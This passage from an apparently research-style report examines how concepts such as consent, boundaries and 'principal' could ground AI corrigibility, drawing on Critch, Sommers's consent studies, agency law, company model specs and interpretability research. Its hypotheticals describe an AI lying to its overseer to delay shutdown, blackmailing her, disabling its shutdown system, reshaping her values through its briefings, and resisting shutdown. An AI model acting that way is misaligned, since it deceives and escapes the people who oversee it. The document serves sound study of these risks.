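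The amount of mutual information is a poor guide to how serious a crossing is. If the surgeon removes the appendix of 99% of sleeping patients without asking, the decision carries only about 0.08 bits, since we could nearly always guess it. If the surgeon always does it, the decision carries none, because mutual information requires variation. We could fix this by asking what would happen if the surgeon acted differently, the kind of question Kenton and colleagues ask in their causal test for agents.

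Lies are a harder problem. Suppose the AI tells its overseer that a shutdown will ruin the samples in the freezer, when the freezer is empty. The words reach her ears, which are part of her passive boundary, and her mind changes afterwards. Once we know what she heard, learning that the freezer is empty doesn't help us predict what she will do next, so infiltration is zero. It would also be zero if the AI had told the truth or threatened her.

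*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), a plain-language account of Critch's idea, defines a boundary violation as infiltration and gives mind control as an example. A commenter objects that knowing an attacker can reach you only through your normal inputs isn't much comfort. Those inputs are the obvious route of attack for a superintelligent AI that talks to people.

The decision rule doesn't solve this problem. An overseer who postpones a shutdown whenever she hears that it would spoil samples is following her own rule even when the AI has lied to her about the samples. If she would also postpone the shutdown to stop the AI from publishing her private letters, she is following her rule when it blackmails her. Critch's test seems to count any yes as consent if the person's mind produces it in response to what she perceives. He also requires that a system's decisions not destroy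 its boundary later, which would rule out a lie that led the overseer to drink poison, but not one that only wasted an hour of her time.

### Finding the boundary

Critch's account also requires a fact about where each system ends. He describes the boundary as an approximate Markov blanket with a direction. A Markov blanket around some variables is a set of other variables whose values, once known, make the first variables independent of everything else. This is the earlier mediation condition applied to an inside and an outside.

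Scott Garrabrant, another AI safety researcher, agreed with most of Critch's post but doubted the split between active and passive parts. Critch would assign each feature of the boundary to whichever side controls it more. Garrabrant replied that some features seem to belong to both sides or neither, so the resulting categories may not be natural. Another commenter asked how a baby's boundary forms during and after pregnancy, and what personal space two people have when locked in a closet together. The commenter would rather ask which boundaries would work well in a given situation. On this view, boundaries seem more like something people agree on than something they discover.

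Another objection is that agents move. In *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, the model's variables are the physical properties of small regions of space and time, and a grasshopper may hop in either of two directions. A fixed set of regions large enough to contain the grasshopper whichever way it hops would also contain a lot of empty air. Demski (2023), in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, credits the argument to Eisenstat. If the model already had a variable for the grasshopper, the blanket wouldn't be needed to find it.

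Wentworth replied that a blanket can be any quantity we could calculate from the physical state, and needn't be a fixed set of regions. For example, it could be the temperature of the grasshopper's skin, wherever the skin is. Demski accepted this and withdrew the objection. But he and Eisenstat note that if a blanket doesn't have to correspond to places in a causal diagram, it may be harder to say which parts of it are inputs and which are outputs. Critch's account depends on that difference.

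In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue that Markov blankets belong to models rather than to the world. They mainly criticize the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose followers use Markov blankets to say where organisms and minds end. They consider a doctor who tests a patient's knee reflex. Nerve cells in the spine make the leg kick if the hammer strikes or if the patient's brain sends a command. The hammer and the command have the same position in the diagram because both cause the same nerve signal. If we start by counting the command as inside the patient, the hammer becomes part of her Markov blanket, and nothing in the mathematics shows that it belongs to the doctor.

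The blanket also moves when a modeller adds detail. The hammer acts on a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spine, and each added step changes which variable comes last before the patient's interior. Critch can reply that his variables describe the whole world, not a simplified model. That answers part of the objection, but someone still has to divide the world into his four parts.

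Beck and Ramstead (2025) offer a more practical reply in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*. Their algorithm labels each of many small elements as object, boundary or environment. The labels can change over time, so the boundary can move. On a simulated burning fuse, the algorithm labelled the flame as an object that travelled along the fuse and disappeared when the flame went out. On a simulated cell, it gave the membrane and the nucleus separate labels, and changed those labels as each structure took on a new form.

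Beck and Ramstead concede that a system contains exponentially many possible blankets. They choose the one that gives the simplest description of the whole system and don't claim that the chosen objects have special metaphysical status. The algorithm sometimes chose the burnt part of the fuse as its object, but that version scored worse. Their criterion is close to Dennett's test for real patterns, and I think it is good enough for cells and people. Two observers with similar data would probably draw an overseer's boundary in about the same place. They would still need a way to tell an honest request from a lie that crosses the boundary properly.

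### Permission on record

Consent may have a better chance as a natural latent, the kind of variable that is guaranteed to carry over to other world models. In an example invented for this report, a patient is equally likely to have given or not given permission for an operation. The two signs of permission are a form in the hospital's files and a nurse's memory. Each is right 99% of the time, and their errors are independent.

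Permission mediates exactly between the two signs, because they agree only in so far as both reflect it. Redundancy is nearly satisfied. Someone who has seen only the form is still uncertain by

−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits

Since the mediation error is zero, the theorem's bound is twice this, or about 0.16 bits. If a model makes the same predictions about the form and the nurse, anything in it that accounts for the connection between them reveals whether the patient gave permission almost as well as a witness who is right 98% of the time.

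The guarantee depends heavily on how reliable the signs are. If each is right 80% of the time, the redundancy error is 0.72 bits and the bound is 1.44 bits. The patient's answer is only one bit, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The signs must be right about 89% of the time before the bound drops below one bit. Pooling weak signs helps a little. With two batches of three independent signs, where each sign is right 80% of the time, the bound is about 0.81 bits.

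Recorded permission can therefore pass the test. People sign forms, call witnesses and keep copies so that the answer can be recovered from several places.

A signed form and a nurse's memory of the patient saying yes don't show whether her consent was valid. Both would be the same whether the surgeon lied about the price or told the truth. Other evidence, such as his letters to the insurer and the later bill, might together show very reliably that he lied, but it wouldn't show whether the lie cancelled her consent. Deciding that requires a rule, and people who know all the facts disagree about what the rule is.

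### What people count as consent

On the standard view among philosophers and in much of the law, a person consents only if she decides knowingly, competently and freely, so fraud, incapacity and coercion should each invalidate consent. *Commonsense Consent* (Sommers 2020) tested whether ordinary Americans agree.

She gave them short stories in which one person has a condition for agreeing to something, and the other person knows this and lies about it. Each participant rated how far the deceived person had consented, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). Between 48 and 100 people rated each of these stories:

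| Agreement | The lie | Average rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sleeping with a date | He says he isn't married | 77 |
| Ankle surgery | The surgeon says insurance will pay | 67 |
| Police search of a flat | The officers say they are looking for drugs, not guns | 82 |
| Taking part in research | The investigator misstates its purpose | 73 |
| Buying a house | The seller says there are no termites | 73 |

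The participants still judged the liars harshly, rating the married man's behaviour 85 out of 100 for wrongness and 13 for likeability. When Sommers gave all five stories to a nationally representative sample of 252 people, the ratings didn't differ significantly between stories, so the pattern isn't limited to sex or medicine. But opinion was divided. In the surgery story, 35% gave the maximum rating and about a third gave the midpoint or lower.

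To check whether participants took "consent" to mean only saying yes, Sommers compared a lie with blackmail. In one story, Kevin gets Ann to sleep with him by hiding his marriage, and in the other by threatening to spread an embarrassing secret. People in a pilot test had judged the two tactics about equally wrong. Ann says yes in both stories, but the average consent rating was 76 for the lie and 31 for the blackmail. Many participants explained that Ann had still made her own choice when she was deceived but had no choice when she was blackmailed.

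In another experiment, participants rated how consensual the encounter was on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 5.5 for the lie, 3.2 for the blackmail, and 3.9 for a third version in which Kevin bought Ann drinks until she could hardly stand.

Another study weakens the result somewhat. A surgeon who is operating on Sophia's ankle also corrects a bunion on her other foot, at her expense. In one version she had refused the bunion surgery, and in the other she had agreed because he falsely told her that insurance would pay. The average consent rating was 8 after the refusal and 42 after the lie. Participants also thought that the surgeon who lied deserved less punishment for operating, so agreement obtained by the lie still made a moral difference to them. But 42 is below the midpoint, and 60% of those who read about the lie would still have found him liable for battery, which means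 touching someone without authorisation, compared with 69% of those who read about the refusal. That difference could be due to chance.

Sommers concludes that people care whether a lie concerns the essence of the act. A patient who agrees to one operation hasn't consented if the surgeon performs another, but most people think she has if he performs the agreed operation after lying about the price. In *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023), Sommers later looked for a way to identify the essence of an act without asking about consent. A test based on how people use the word "by" to describe actions predicted their consent judgments, but one based on the phrase "basically doing" didn't.

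An AI that learns consent from ordinary human judgments would probably learn to count some agreement obtained by lying as consent, which is a problem. Suppose it gets its overseer to agree to a delay by inventing the freezer. On the standard view, she hasn't consented to the delay. On the ordinary view, she probably has, though the AI did wrong by lying. If the AI had instead told her that a button would delay the shutdown by an hour when it actually disabled the shutdown system, she wouldn't have consented on either view. Her yes would pass Critch's test in both cases, and in the blackmail case too, so the test matches neither view.

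### Different rules in different places

American law also has different rules for when fraud invalidates consent. A surgeon who obtains a patient's agreement by fraud commits battery, but a contract signed because of fraud stands unless the deceived buyer cancels it. Courts disagree about whether consent to a search is voluntary if the police lied to get in. According to a 2007 count that Sommers cites, only seven states let any fraud invalidate consent to sex, while several others required an especially serious lie. In Canada, a Supreme Court judge argued in 1998 that any important deception could invalidate it.

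The law is sometimes more lenient than public opinion. In most American jurisdictions, sex obtained by a threat to reveal a secret isn't legally rape, though most of Sommers's participants thought it wasn't consensual. Jurisdictions also differ over whether consent is a state of mind or an outward expression of one. At a 2018 sexual assault trial in Pennsylvania, the jurors asked for the legal definition of consent, and the judge told them to decide what it meant to them.

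These differences count against the idea that valid consent has one natural boundary that any good observer would find. But once we specify a court and its rules, a well-informed observer can often predict what that court would accept, and its ruling then affects records, payments and the behaviour of everyone who relies on it. "Valid according to this court" could therefore be a good latent variable, just as collective acceptance can make it a plain fact that someone is a judge. The concept persists as long as the institution does. An organisation that wants an AI to respect consent would do well to state its own rule, for example that a false statement by the AI cancels any permission it helped to obtain.

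All the participants in these studies were American adults, so the agreement across the five stories shows only that one population applies its concept consistently. Similar studies elsewhere could show how much of the concept other human cultures share.

### Agreeing to be changed

People sometimes agree to let someone change what they want. A smoker may ask a hypnotist to take away his craving for cigarettes, and an overseer may ask an AI to make its best case against a shutdown. Harms's measure would count the hypnotist's success as manipulation, because the smoker ends up with different wants. Critch's example of paramecia suggests a better answer, because each one opens its membrane under the rule it has before the exchange of DNA changes them both.

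Consent has limits. Under American law, police officers who get permission to look for particular items may not use it for a general search. Similarly, an overseer who asks an AI for arguments hasn't agreed to flattery. But she can't approve every argument before hearing it, and some techniques work only if she doesn't notice them. She could agree in general terms to hidden techniques, as patients do when they join a trial in which some will receive a placebo, but she would have to trust the AI not to go further than she imagined.

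American research rules handle a similar problem by involving a third party. Researchers who plan to deceive their participants must ask an ethics board to waive or alter the usual consent requirements. The board can allow the study without anyone having to claim that the participants gave fully informed consent. An AI that wanted to use hidden persuasion for its overseer's benefit could likewise ask a third party for permission, though it might try to persuade that party too.

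Asking for permission is itself a way of influencing someone. In two laboratory studies, Sommers and Bohns (*The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, 2019) made a highly intrusive request of 209 people, asking them to hand over their phones for a search, and almost everyone did. Far fewer people in a separate group thought agreeing was reasonable. Sommers and Bohns argue that observers underestimate how much pressure people feel to comply. An overseer might likewise say yes when an AI asks whether it may try to change her mind, simply because refusing feels rude.

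Approval that comes only afterwards is harder to interpret. Outside emergencies, an American surgeon who operates on a competent adult without consent commits battery, even if the operation succeeds and does no harm. Contract law gives more weight to a later decision. A defrauded home buyer can cancel the contract or keep the house, but she makes that decision after learning of the fraud.

Suppose an overseer would have refused at noon to let the AI try to change her opinions, but it does so anyway and at six o'clock she is glad it did. If the AI has told her exactly what it did and why, and has changed only her beliefs about the laboratory, she is in much the same position as the buyer who keeps the house. If it has changed what she cares about, her approval may be another effect of the influence, and telling her everything won't correct for that.

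She clearly refused at noon and clearly approved at six, but the two answers don't express a single underlying yes or no. An accurate world model would keep separate variables for what she permitted and what she later endorsed. It could predict both perfectly without determining which one should have restrained the AI. American law on surgery gives priority to what the patient permitted beforehand.

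## Who the principal is, and what makes them so

A cleaner can agree to delay an AI's shutdown as clearly as its overseer can, but the cleaner's agreement doesn't count because he isn't the AI's principal. The term comes from the law of agency, which covers people who act for others. If a letting agent signs a lease on a landlord's instructions, the lease binds the landlord, who is the principal. American law requires both sides to agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. People therefore become principals through an arrangement with someone else, not through any quality of their own.

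Economists adopted the term to study what goes wrong in such arrangements. In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Michael Jensen and William Meckling consider a manager who owns his whole company. Every pound he spends on a grander office costs him a pound. If he sells 40% of the shares, each pound costs him only 60 pence, so he'll probably spend more. The new shareholders can pay someone to monitor him, and he can pay for guarantees of good behaviour, but some loss will remain. Jensen and Meckling call the total of these three amounts agency costs.

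Their theory takes it for granted who the principal is and what the principal wants. An AI has to work out both.

### A person and an authority

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose training an AI whose only ultimate goal is to empower its "designated human principal" to guide, correct and control it. Any other task, such as fetching coffee, would matter to the AI only as part of that goal. Harms specifies elsewhere that the principal must be a particular person or group, not an input channel or whoever knows the password, because nobody can be honest with a developer's console or manipulate one. He had the same relationship between an AI and its principal in mind when he objected that Wentworth and Lorell's restaurant has no owner.

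This concept of a principal has two parts. One is a physical and psychological system that gives instructions, such as a woman with a voice, a memory and opinions about the laboratory. The other is the authority that makes her instructions count. Potham and Harms suggest several ways for an AI to store what it knows about its principal, including a written prompt, an external memory and changes to the model's own weights. All of these could record her character and preferences, but an AI could know just as much about the cleaner without the cleaner being its principal. Her authority must therefore come from something else, and the word "designated" suggests that it comes from her being designated as the principal.

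In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), the philosopher John Searle explains such roles by imagining a tribe that builds a wall around its territory. At first the wall keeps strangers out because it is hard to climb. It gradually crumbles into a line of stones that anyone could step over, but the line still works as a boundary, now only because people accept it as one. Searle calls this a status function, and gives its general form as "X counts as Y in context C". Money and presidents work in the same way, and so does a principal. A particular woman counts as the AI's overseer in a particular laboratory, and that status gives her rights that her colleagues lack.

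People mostly accept general rules and don't consider each case separately. Searle points out that a banknote that falls through a crack in the mint's floor is still money, even though nobody ever thinks of it as money. A forged note isn't money, however many shops take it. Similarly, a thief who logs in with the overseer's password doesn't become the principal, even if he fools everyone. The overseer is the principal because people accept a rule, perhaps that the director appoints the overseer, and the director appointed her.

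### Why a good model would keep the role

Suppose the director replaces Dana with Omar as overseer at noon on Friday. Neither changes much physically. But that afternoon the staff start taking their questions to Omar, the doors open for his key card, and a technician who gets conflicting orders follows Omar's. A model that described Dana and Omar in great detail but could not represent who held the post would predict these changes badly.

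The role of principal comes close to being a natural latent. Information about who holds it is redundant, since an observer can learn who the overseer is from the contract, the access records or the technician's behaviour. The role also mediates between these sources, because once she knows who the overseer is, she can learn little more from the access records about whose orders the technician will follow.

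A finer model might replace the role with a list of what each employee believes about who is in charge. It would better predict the behavior of a technician who missed the announcement. But most of these beliefs agree, because the same appointment caused them, so anyone with the list could easily recover the role from it. An AI that had to predict thousands of offices would also save a lot of effort by using one variable for each post. This argument for keeping the role is strong when people mostly agree about who holds the post, and weakens as they disagree.

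### Whom an AI ought to obey

An AI can have an accurate concept of its principal without obeying her or knowing whether she deserves to be obeyed. If a colonel seizes a ministry and the clerks accept his orders, a good model of the ministry will represent him as the person in charge. Potham and Harms set no moral test for the role. In one of their training examples, the principal orders a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and the AI refuses and offers accurate history instead. They label this response a failure of corrigibility because the AI is pursuing something other than the principal's power to direct it. They rely on outside protections, such as certifying and auditing principals, holding them legally responsible, and setting technical limits that no principal can override. Harms accepts that the strategy is doomed if nobody is wise and benevolent enough to fill the role.

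A further problem is that an AI could change who holds a role that depends on acceptance by persuading people, whereas it can't warm a room by convincing everyone that the room is warm. If it convinced enough people that Omar was the rightful overseer, or that the director should no longer choose, its principal could really change. Its world model would then be accurate, and it would be obeying the right person by the rule people now accepted.

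### One person on two days

On Monday the overseer tells the AI to send its test results to the director every evening, and on Tuesday she tells it to stop. The AI should obviously stop, but Harms lists why the later instruction wins as an open question. Her knowing more on Tuesday can't be the whole explanation. She may have forgotten something since Monday, and she'll probably know even more on Wednesday, which is no reason to ignore her on Tuesday.

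A better answer is that nobody can correct an AI whose old instructions never lose their force. Suppose the AI gave every instruction equal weight, and its principal had confirmed the evening report on thirty separate days. She would have to cancel it thirty-one times. Harms ran into this problem when he extended his mathematical measure of corrigibility over time. His first version weighted every moment equally, so no number of later orders could erase an early one. But correction requires only that the newer order overrides the older one fairly soon, so an AI could take a minute to change course and still be correctable, but not a century.

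The harder case is an instruction about how to treat later instructions. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her to think of him as having ceased to exist if he loses his ideals. In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

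Parfit argues that what matters in a person's survival is the connection between earlier and later memories, intentions and character, and that this connection comes in degrees. A complete model of the nobleman's brain would show how strongly he was still connected to his younger self, but it wouldn't contain a further fact about whether he was "really" the same person, so his wife couldn't learn from it whose wishes to follow.

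The authority is intact in this case, since nobody else claims to be the husband or the overseer, but it belongs to one person whose psychology contains two conflicting wills. Institutions can choose a rule for which will prevails. American agency law generally lets principals withdraw an agent's authority even if they promised not to, which favours the later self. A durable power of attorney stays in force after the person who signed it loses the capacity to decide, which protects the earlier self.

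An AI could also choose the wrong version of a person as its principal without being asked to. Harms considers one that takes its principal to be Alice as she would be after much more thought. It might resist when the actual Alice tries to shut it down, because it is waiting to serve someone who doesn't exist yet. He guesses, without much confidence, that a long conversation with the actual Alice would persuade it that it had made a mistake.

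Harms has also imagined an ontological shift in a fictional AI, Cora, who used to think of her principal as one lasting thing. As her understanding improves, she finds it more natural to separate his body, memories, values and legal identity, and "what he wants" becomes ambiguous. Harms thinks she should treat this as a warning sign, report it, and keep as closely as she can to the old concept. She should also offer to write down her reasoning and shut down if her principal can't follow it. This is a sensible precaution, but it works only if Cora notices the change and still cares about the old concept after finding a better one.

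### A company whose officers disagree

A company can be a principal without having a brain, so something has to stand in for a single will. Usually this is a procedure, such as a vote. Suppose three directors agree to shut an AI down only if it has misreported its results and the fault is likely to recur:

| Director | Has it misreported? | Is the fault likely to recur? | Shut it down? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
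| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The company wants a shutdown if the directors vote on the two reasons, but not if they vote on the conclusion. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no method of combining individual judgments that meets a few modest conditions can avoid all such contradictions. Even an AI that knew every director's opinion couldn't work out what the company wanted without knowing which procedure the company had adopted.

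The rule that suits one person also works badly for a group. If five directors vote and the AI treats each vote as a correction of the one before, the last speaker decides the outcome. Harms suggests treating the consensus of a small group as the principal, but he lists as an open question whether a team can be a principal at all. Potham and Harms leave systems with several principals to later research.

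In these examples the company has no single psychological will, so its authority supplies a procedure for deciding what counts as its will. That authority can also fail. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. The board had the formal power to dismiss him, but too few of the people affected would accept the decision. During those few days, an AI told to obey "the company" would have had to predict which side would win, or wait.

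### A principal whom the AI has changed

Suppose an AI has written its overseer's briefings for a year. She used to worry about keeping control of it, but now she cares mostly about the research it favours. She is the same woman by any ordinary standard, her contract still names her, and her colleagues accept her authority. When she tells the AI to disable its shutdown system, she seems to meet both parts of the concept of a principal.

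Jensen and Meckling's shareholders can restrain a manager because he didn't create their interest in the company's profits. If an AI has produced its overseer's wishes, she is no longer independent of it, and in obeying her it is partly obeying itself. Whether she or the AI is giving the order then depends on the reference frame.

The AI could follow her earlier wishes instead, but it would be rejecting a correction from its living principal because of its own theory about who she really is. An incorrigible AI could always offer that excuse. Harms's measure of value change would penalise the AI for altering her, but wouldn't determine whom it should obey afterwards. There may also be no definite earlier state to return to. Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that a person's goals are under-determined as well as easy to manipulate.

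If a client makes a large gift to her solicitor, English law presumes that he influenced her improperly. He has to show that she acted freely, usually by proving that she had independent advice. A laboratory could likewise refuse to let an overseer loosen the controls on an AI until someone who doesn't read the AI's briefings has reviewed the decision. This would limit the overseer's authority without settling which of her wishes are truly hers. The rule works only if the AI hasn't influenced the reviewer too.

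### How Anthropic and OpenAI choose

Companies that build AI systems settle much of this by stating who the principals are. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. In Anthropic's summary, Claude's principals are the company itself, the operators who build products with Claude, and the people who use those products. According to *Understanding Principals*, an unofficial copy of the relevant chapter, Anthropic has the highest authority, and its official processes determine what it has decided. This rule resolves ordinary disagreements between officers, but not a dispute about which process is official.

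The constitution bases this ranking on current laws and norms, which make Anthropic responsible for training and overseeing Claude, and not on a claim that Anthropic is especially wise. This is very close to Searle's account, in which a role rests on what people accept.

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, in its late-2025 editions, ranks instructions by their source. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. System rules come next, followed by instructions from developers, instructions from users, and defaults that any of these can change. Text that a model finds on a web page has no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives it some.

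Ranking messages by source is much easier than recognising a particular woman, but it comes close to treating a channel as the principal, which Harms warned against. Anyone who steals a developer's access key can send messages that carry the developer's authority. A written rule also has no effect unless the model has learned it. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution, and says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the document.

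## What trained AI models show about these concepts

A company can write down who an AI's principals are, but finding out which concepts the AI has learned requires examining the trained model. Researchers can't look up a concept directly in a neural network, so they search its activations (thousands of numbers for each input) for patterns that match the concept. If networks with very different training kept developing the same patterns, that would suggest that the world largely determines which concepts a good model uses.

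### Convergence between models

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are already converging on one statistical model of reality as they become more capable, whether they learn from pictures or text.

Huh and colleagues' main test used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. A vision model turned each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model did the same with each caption. For each item, they then found the ten others with the most similar numbers in each model. If the two models had two of those ten in common for a picture of a lighthouse and its caption, the score was 0.2. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the average score reached only 0.16 out of 1. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement.

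They also gave a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Some networks learn to treat two things as similar if they turn up together more often than chance would predict:

similarity(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

If fog appears in 10% of scenes, lighthouses in 1%, and both in 0.5%, they occur together five times as often as they would by chance. If every scene has exactly one picture and one caption, and no two scenes share either, pictures and captions give the same figure. Similarly, Huh and colleagues found that the colours that occur together in photographs and the colour words that occur together in text both give roughly the arrangement of colours that people perceive.

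The proof depends on that one-to-one match, but real captions leave things out. Some ideas also have no obvious picture. Huh and colleagues give the example of the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to photograph. In this respect, consent is much more like freedom of speech than like blue. They also point out that AI researchers often try to make systems that think like people, which could produce human-like concepts even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

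Later tests have weakened the evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that bigger networks can look more alike for uninteresting reasons. On some measures, longer lists of numbers match better by accident. Bigger networks also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, so more layers mean more chances of a lucky match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and measured how much agreement remained. They counted only agreement above a threshold τ that shuffled data rarely exceeds:

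corrected score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ)

A score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes about 0.17. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this adjustment lowered the correlation between agreement and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common measure that compares all the items at once. The correlation stayed near 0.85 when agreement was measured by the overlap of nearest neighbours. The researchers conclude that models increasingly agree about which things are close to each other, but not about how far apart things are.

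Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the neighbours agree in any detail. The original test used only 1,024 pictures, so two models might both choose a red van as the nearest neighbour of a red car because nothing was closer. With 15 million pictures to choose from, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. The agreement score between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 with these larger collections, so the measure still worked. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours instead of the nearest ten, agreement between pictures and text held steady. The models share broad categories, which the researchers say one would expect from overlapping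 internet data.

Among newer language models, those that scored higher on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer agreed more with vision models, though the trend partly held for those that scored higher on ordinary language prediction. More detailed captions increased agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies disagree largely because their tests differ in strictness. They also think the shuffling correction may remove too much. On one family of language models, the correction turned a rising trend into a falling one, and they could predict the drop without comparing the models with any vision model. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching pair, the correction did not reverse the trend. So whether models converge on the overall arrangement of concepts remains open. A fourth study,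 *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), had found agreement in the shortest network of links that joins all the items. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links two models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so that agreement adds little to the earlier evidence.

Agreement between language models needn't come from the world either. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and found that they looked more alike before training, when their parameters were random, than after. It attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared designs and data. A philosophical critique, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), argues that researchers need some criterion for what a representation is about, or they may mistake an accidental correlation for a concept.

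Agreement on broad categories isn't enough for corrigibility. Two models could both group conversations about shutdown separately from conversations about football, but disagree about which shutdown conversations were manipulative. Koepke and colleagues found the least agreement on fine distinctions of this kind.

### Chess without human teachers

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, is a better test in one respect, because it learned chess entirely by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It plays far better than any person.

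In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's neural network. They took about 100,000 positions from human games and calculated the value of each concept in each position, such as how mobile the pieces are or whether the opponent threatens checkmate. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish, a conventional chess program with human chess knowledge written into it. For each concept, they then trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts the concept's value from a weighted sum of the network's activations. They kept the formula simple so that accurate predictions would depend on the network having computed the concept, not the probe.

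They scored each probe by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. For Stockfish's overall judgement of a position, r² was very low early in training but rose above 0.75 in the middle layers of the trained network. Many concepts started to become readable at about the same time, around 32,000 steps into the million-step training run, and a second run gave similar results.

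Human concepts therefore mostly appeared as AlphaZero became stronger. Threats and the balance of material (roughly, whose pieces are worth more) were exceptions. In well-trained networks, the probes detected them best in the early layers and much less well in the later ones. AlphaZero may use these concepts as intermediate steps and then discard them, or it may store them in a form that a simple probe can't detect.

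Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar decline in another chess network, which plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Their probes recognised six strategic concepts with about 80–85% accuracy in the early layers and 50–65% by the fifteenth of eighteen layers. They conclude that the network becomes less human-like as it gets better at chess, but they compared the layers of one network, not weaker networks with stronger ones. Later layers may hold less information about a concept because earlier layers have already used it, so the decline doesn't show that the network has outgrown the concept.

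They also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the main pieces but keeps the same strategic ideas. Accuracy for knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to dislodge) fell from 84% to 72% with their best method, and the other concepts also became harder to recognise. The apparently general concepts were partly tied to familiar positions. A probe for manipulation could fail in the same way if an AI used a new method of manipulation.

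A probe also can't show that a network uses a concept. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may have detected something merely correlated with the human concept. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether AlphaZero uses human strategic concepts by pushing its activations towards them. AlphaZero then solved more puzzles that depended on the concept, provided that the researchers had located it accurately. At least some human concepts therefore affect AlphaZero's moves.

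Their main aim was to find concepts that people lack. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, so Schut and colleagues compared the continuations it preferred with ones it rejected. They looked for a direction *v* in the activations, meaning a particular weighted combination of the numbers, that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ stands for the activations in the preferred continuation and z⁻ for those in the rejected one. Such a direction might represent the reason for the choice.

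Schut and colleagues kept a candidate concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27% of the remaining concepts because they could describe them at least as well using patterns from human games.

Four top grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Each saw only 36 to 48 puzzles, and an answer counted as correct if it was the move AlphaZero would play. The improvement could have come from learning the concepts or from getting used to this kind of puzzle. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call the study preliminary in the published version.

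One of the puzzles involved a bishop move that provokes the opponent into advancing a pawn. The advance lets the player sacrifice the queen later for a better position rather than an immediate win. Grandmasters know both ideas. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs mainly in when it treats each one as relevant, because it never learned rules of thumb such as getting the king to safety early. It seems to have kept the human concepts, added others, and weighted them differently.

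Chess makes convergence unusually easy, though, because AlphaZero and a grandmaster have the same board, rules and goal. Their agreement therefore doesn't answer Harwood's objection about minds with different senses and aims, and it isn't evidence about consent, since a chess position contains no one who can give it.

### Deception, corrigibility and other people's beliefs

Researchers have looked for the concepts that corrigibility needs mainly in language models. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2024), Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues worked with multiple-choice questions about seven kinds of behaviour, one of which was corrigibility. A question might ask whether the model would let its developers change its goals. They ran the model on each question twice, once with the corrigible answer filled in and once with the other answer, and averaged the difference in activations:

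v = average of (a⁺ − a⁻)

Adding a multiple of *v* to the model's activations while it answered new questions made corrigible answers more likely, and subtracting it made them less likely. These changes also affected the model's open-ended answers.

So the model represents something about corrigible answers in a simple form, and this representation affects its output. But the questions ask a chatbot to describe itself, so the direction might stand for agreeableness, or for the way obedient robots talk in fiction. And a model that says it would accept a shutdown may act differently when it has a task to finish and access to the off switch.

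Such directions don't always work in new contexts. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering on a much wider range of behaviours in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. The effect varied greatly between questions, and for some behaviours steering had the opposite of the intended effect on nearly half the questions. Part of the apparent success came from irrelevant patterns, such as a preference for one of the answer letters. The directions often worked with reworded prompts, but for several behaviours a reasonable change of wording made them fail.

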